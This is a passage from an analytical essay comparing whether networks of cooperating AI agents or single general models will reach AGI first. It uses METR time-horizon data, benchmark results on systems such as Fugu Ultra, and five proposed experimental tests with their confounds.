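This comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because Sakana AI needed time to test and launch its product, while the formula assumes that someone can build the network as soon as its members exist. But even if Sakana AI had launched Fugu Ultra on the day Opus 4.8 came out, Fugu Ultra would have led for only 12 days. A network that included Fable 5 might also have scored above 80.3 and led until the next strong model appeared. Anthropic has been releasing models quickly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and that it matched or beat Fable 5 on most coding and knowledge-work tests at half the price.

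One software test can't show how long networks would lead single models to AGI, because AGI requires many abilities at once. A single model reaches AGI only when its slowest ability crosses the threshold, so the lead depends on g and r for that ability. Suppose that ability is judgment. If networks gained 4 points on a test of it and single models improved by 2 points a year, the lead would be two years. Networks that gained nothing on the test would have no lead, however well they did at coding.

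Judgment may well improve more slowly than other abilities. METR's latest evaluation, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes tasks without a simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If all the leading models lack good judgment, no member of a network can supply it, so combining models probably helps less with these tasks than with software. But single models may also take longer to improve at them, because developers can't easily reward good judgment in training.

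### How much work a single agent can do

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues cited a three-hour limit on software tasks, which is based on METR's 50% time horizon. METR records how long experts take to do a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, according to a METR result published in the same month as the patchwork paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, after METR added longer tasks, the horizon of the best models was about a human work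 week in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months.

The doubling time gives another way to estimate the lead. If a network can handle tasks k times as long as a single agent can, and the single agent's horizon doubles every d months, then

$$\text{lead} = d \times \log_2 k$$

With d = 3.6, handling tasks twice as long amounts to a lead of 3.6 months, and handling tasks ten times as long amounts to a lead of about a year. In Anchan and Sen's ledger test, the single agent's success rate fell to about half at 20 transactions and the chain's did so somewhere between 20 and 50, so k, the ratio of the two lengths, was between 1 and 2.5. If that ratio held for frontier models, which is far from certain, the chain's lead would be under five months.

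This estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its current length, and the growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

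METR's tasks are also hard to divide. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Single agents are therefore improving quickly at the kind of work where a group helps least.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's figures badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, but by Naam's figures, the companies' own data on internal work imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

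His comparison mixes different kinds of task, but METR agrees with the general point. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. The three-hour figure may therefore still hold for messy work. Slower growth on such work would also lengthen the lead of any network that helps with it. But messy tasks are often hard to split up and hand over too, so there is no particular reason to think k is large for them.

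Progress may also be speeding up, which would shorten the lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If networks still add the same number of points as before, doubling the pace would make their lead last about half as long.

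### Models that learn to work in teams

The formula for the lead treats the gain from a network as fixed, but companies are trying to increase it. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists parallel subagents among the features of both models, and Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 to delegate. If each new model is better at working with others, g could grow along with r, and the lead might not shrink. For example, if training models to work together doubled Fugu Ultra's gain of 4.5 points and single models improved twice as fast, the lead would still be about a month.

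This is a good reply to the claim that better models will make networks pointless. It helps the copies version most, because a company can train copies of its own model together but can't easily train a rival's model to cooperate with them. But when coordination skill moves from the scaffold into the model, the model has still absorbed one of the network's functions, even though more agents are running than before.

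Absorbed functions may also reappear at a higher level. A model that no longer needs help with single steps can take on whole projects, and then someone has to coordinate the projects. Fugu Ultra has already had a coordination problem, which Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse. When all the agents could see everything the first one had done, they tended to follow its approach and contributed little of their own. Sakana AI now hides each agent's actions from the others within a piece of work, except where the orchestrator shares the results, but lets them see what happened in earlier pieces. A single agent would not need this rule, but people designed it by hand, so by Sutton's reasoning a later orchestrator might learn to do without it.

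This cycle could continue indefinitely, which is a good reason to expect networks to remain useful. But the threshold for AGI is one person's competence, and by the time single agents are good enough to staff a network that coordinates a hundred projects, each may already be able to do one person's job. Reappearing functions can make the network the first AGI only if they arrive while single models still lack some ability that an ordinary person has.

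## Observations that would tell the two paths apart

A company that trains a single general model can test it and put a date on the result. A network that becomes general first may have no clear moment of arrival, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, so they suggest some signs to watch for:

- A network of agents routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet the AGI threshold.
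- New collaborations between agents keep producing new kinds of ability, and observers measure how often this happens.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores".

They add that the change may be gradual, in which case observers would learn more from trends than from any threshold. The three signs are reasonable evidence that a network has become very capable, but they are much less useful for finding out where the capability comes from, because all three could also appear if copies of one general model did all the work.

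The first sign depends on what "alone" means. *Raven* (2026), a paper on combining agents, constructs a task in which the agents need one another only because each has different information, like the three agents with the coins. A thousand copies of one model, each with its own permissions, would therefore show the first sign in every domain the model covers.

New collaborations can also start working because the models in them improved. When a company releases a better model and its customers switch to it, many combinations of agents that used to fail will succeed within weeks. Comparing the dates of new abilities with the dates of model releases would help, because abilities that appear between releases are better evidence that the way the agents are organized produced them.

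A graph of interactions shows which agents exchange messages, but not which weights they run on. One orchestrator that keeps calling copies of itself would look like a dense, lasting cluster. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that methods for finding clusters in human social networks would need to handle agents that people delete, restart and copy.

### Five sharper tests

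Each of the first four tests below changes one thing about a system and measures the effect on its score. The fifth concerns the systems people actually use.

| Test | Procedure | Collective-first prediction | Generalist-first prediction | Best current reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | Give the best member the whole system's tools and budget | A wide gap remains | The gap mostly closes | Disputed for small models, unclear for frontier models |
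| Copies for specialists | Replace every member with the strongest generalist | The score falls a lot | The score holds or rises | Mixing small models can help, but often only a little |
| Weaker orchestrator | Keep narrow workers and weaken the component that directs them | The score holds | The score collapses | Mixed, and mostly from small models |
| New releases | Compare the same scaffold with a plain one on each new model | The scaffold's lead lasts | The lead shrinks each time | Shrinks for bug fixing, but not on every kind of task |
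| Diversity in use | Record which models and owners do work the system needs | Many of each | One model does nearly everything | Little public data |

The copies version of the collective-first claim makes the same predictions as the generalist-first side in the second and fifth tests, because it also needs only one model. Those tests mainly apply to the specialist and mixed-generalist versions.

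### Giving the best member the same budget

A network can use more of several resources at once, so it isn't obvious what an equal budget is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Matching all six is rarely possible, so researchers should choose which to match before they see any results. They can claim a gain only if the network beats a baseline of separate attempts that don't communicate and that together used at least as much of the chosen resources. A baseline that used no more than the network and did at least as well is enough to rule a gain out.

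Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 arrangements of agents from nine studies. A fair baseline did at least as well in 356 cases, the agents did better in 51, and the evidence was insufficient in the other 109. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They compared groups of agents with repeated sampling from a model on two reasoning benchmarks, using equal computing budgets. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated sampling, and mixture-of-agents, in which another model call combines several answers, scored 2.7 points higher. The advantage lasted longer on harder tasks. But on one of those benchmarks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents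 scored 7.2 points lower than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. The disagreement could come from the models, since that experiment used only one small model, or from how each study matched the budgets.

Among frontier models, the largest gap between a multi-model system and a single model may be in a task from Sakana AI's report on Fugu. Each system had to write a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters, in which the characters are scattered across the page. Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, and the best single model's scored 0.642. Every system used the same search procedure to improve its program, but one call to Fugu Ultra can involve several calls to other models, so the same number of search steps can take more compute. The test also had only 25 pages.

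### Replacing the specialists with copies

The second test separates the benefit of organizing work from the benefit of having different members. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which all three configurations have the same budget:

| Configuration (invented) | Score |
|---|---|
| Best member alone | 65 |
| Copies of that member in the system's scaffold | 78 |
| The full system, with its different members | 80 |

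The system beats its best member by 15 points. Copies in the same scaffold account for 13 of these, so 13 points come from organization and 2 from specialization:

$$80 - 65 = (78 - 65) + (80 - 78) = 13 + 2$$

On a test with 200 questions, 2 points is four questions, which could easily be chance. The split also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a simple router that sends each question to the member best suited to it, with no other scaffold, scores 70. Starting from that score, specialization accounts for 5 points and organization for 10. Researchers should report results for both orders if they can.

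Even a small contribution from specialization can decide which path came first. If the AGI threshold were 79, only the full system would pass, and a mixed network would have come first because of the 2 points from specialization. At a threshold of 75, the copies would pass too. A network would still have come first, but one model could have supplied all of its breadth.

Published results come mostly from small models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. This result favors mixed networks, but the paper counts differences in prompts and tools, as well as models, as diversity. One of its main comparisons is also with the average of three models run separately, which is an easier standard to beat than copies of the strongest model.

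*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a way to choose teams of three from 11 open models by looking for models that are accurate and make different mistakes. This method gave 75.5% accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 74.7% for choosing on accuracy alone. Either method could choose a mixed team, so the difference measures the value of selecting for complementary skills, not the whole value of mixing. In another small experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two models from different developers. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of copies, but their voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

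A drop in performance after copies of the strongest generalist replace the specialists wouldn't prove that the specialists had mattered. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) explains that many trained orchestrators learn planning and worker selection together, which ties them to a particular set of workers. Such an orchestrator might give a generalist instructions meant for a different model. To account for this, researchers could retrain the orchestrator after the swap or use the paper's design, in which one component plans without knowing the workers and another assigns them.

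### Weakening the orchestrator

This test is informative only if the workers are narrow, because frontier models, such as those TRINITY's tiny coordinator directs, can do the planning themselves.

*OrchBench* (2026) uses a simulation to compare the plans of a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those of a weak one, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. Much of the difference came from handoffs missing from the plans. When the researchers removed the losses from missing handoffs and from compressing context, the two planners became nearly indistinguishable. This suggests that ordinary software could make up for part of an orchestrator's weakness by checking that each result reaches every agent that needs it. But the simulation measures only how much information survives until the final tasks, not whether the plan was a sensible way to approach the problem, which is where a general model should help most.

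The opposite experiment keeps a strong model at the top and weakens the workers. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports one on search tasks, with a verifier in charge of a search agent and an answering agent. Replacing the two lower agents' 7-billion-weight model with a 3-billion-weight one left performance almost unchanged and cut costs by 41.8%. That fits the generalist-first view that the top of the system matters most, although 3 billion weights may be enough for these tasks.

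A more decisive version would weaken the orchestrator and the workers separately, by the same amount, on unfamiliar tasks. This shouldn't be hard to set up, because the software for the Google study that Kim and Liu describe can assign different models to each role, such as GPT-5 as orchestrator and a cheaper Gemini model as worker.

### Carrying a scaffold over to new models

The formula for a network's lead assumes that its advantage in points stays constant. The fourth test checks this by running the same two scaffolds, one elaborate and one plain, on successive models.

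*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat a minimal one at repairing software by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. The absorption argument predicts this narrowing, but the stronger model also had fewer failures left to fix, which would shrink the gap even if the scaffold remained as useful.

On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, elaborate scaffolds sometimes helped strong models more than weak ones, because the weak ones couldn't use the added components. Hu and colleagues also tested subagents separately. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design or code generation, could make results worse. Those with jobs specific to the task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, helped more reliably. These setups all divided the work around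 a single model, so the results support the copies version at most.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Results on the harder GAIA questions contradicted this. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. The gap depended more on the model's developer than on its capability, and was only 6 points for GPT-5.5.

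These results have some weaknesses. The 28 points exclude runs affected by a software fault, and the figure drops to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The plain scaffold also had slightly different tools. More importantly, Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode. A model that can reason at length may do much of the planning that the scaffolds supplied.

The choice of comparison can determine the direction of the trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) measured the advantage of scaffolds on very small models in four ways. Only one measure showed a clear decline, and that was because the baselines had changed. Researchers should therefore settle on both the scaffold and the comparison before the next model comes out.

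### Counting models and owners

Suppose a deployed system divides its work among several models, and model i does a share $p_i$. The effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Three models that share the work equally give a result of 3. If one does 80% of the work and the other two do 10% each, the result is about 1.5. Researchers could calculate the same measure for owners.

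A system that spreads its calls evenly over several models may not need all of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu Ultra divided its calls quite evenly among models from three companies, sending most mathematics to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology to Gemini. Its overall score was 50.0, barely more than the 49.8 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored alone.

It would be better to remove one owner's models at a time and see how far the score falls. Sakana AI says customers can exclude particular models or providers without retraining, so an outsider could probably try this. Excluding all but one model would come close to the second test, though the orchestrator would still have been trained with a mixed team.

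There seems to be no public survey of how much necessary work models from different owners do in deployed systems. Counts of traffic between companies don't measure this, because most of the known traffic is agents fetching data or using services.

### What can spoil a reading

Unequal compute can make organization look better than it is. In the invented example, suppose the score of 65 came from a single attempt, and the same model scores 73 when given the whole system's compute budget. Then 8 of the 15 points come from compute, 5 from organization and 2 from specialization. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they compared debate with voting. The debate's gain over a single answer came from sampling several answers, not from the discussion.

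Human help is easier to miss, since people may have supplied it before the test began. For the Japanese letters, an expert described the rules for reading them and marked the correct order on all 25 pages, which let the search score each program. Every system got this help, so the comparison is fair, but the result doesn't show that any of them could have learned to read the letters without it. Anyone testing a network's generality should record who wrote its prompts, chose its roles and checked its intermediate results.

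A stronger model can provide hidden help in the same way. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22, while scaffolds built by stronger models raised it by as much as 0.31. A network of weak agents using a scaffold built by a stronger model could therefore pass the third test even though part of its competence came from a generalist that is no longer in the network.

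Outsiders can compare a network only with the best model they can use, so they might announce that a network had reached AGI first when a company had already built, but not released, an equally capable single model. Only dated results from the companies' internal tests could correct this mistake. In the fourth test, a scaffold's lead may likewise seem to last for months only because a company is holding back the model that would end it.

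Finally, most of the readings come from multiple-choice questions, software and web research. A network could pass the first two tests on all of these and still be unable to learn a new job. Running the tests on each of the ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, including long-term memory, would be more informative. The results for abilities that single models still lack would matter most.
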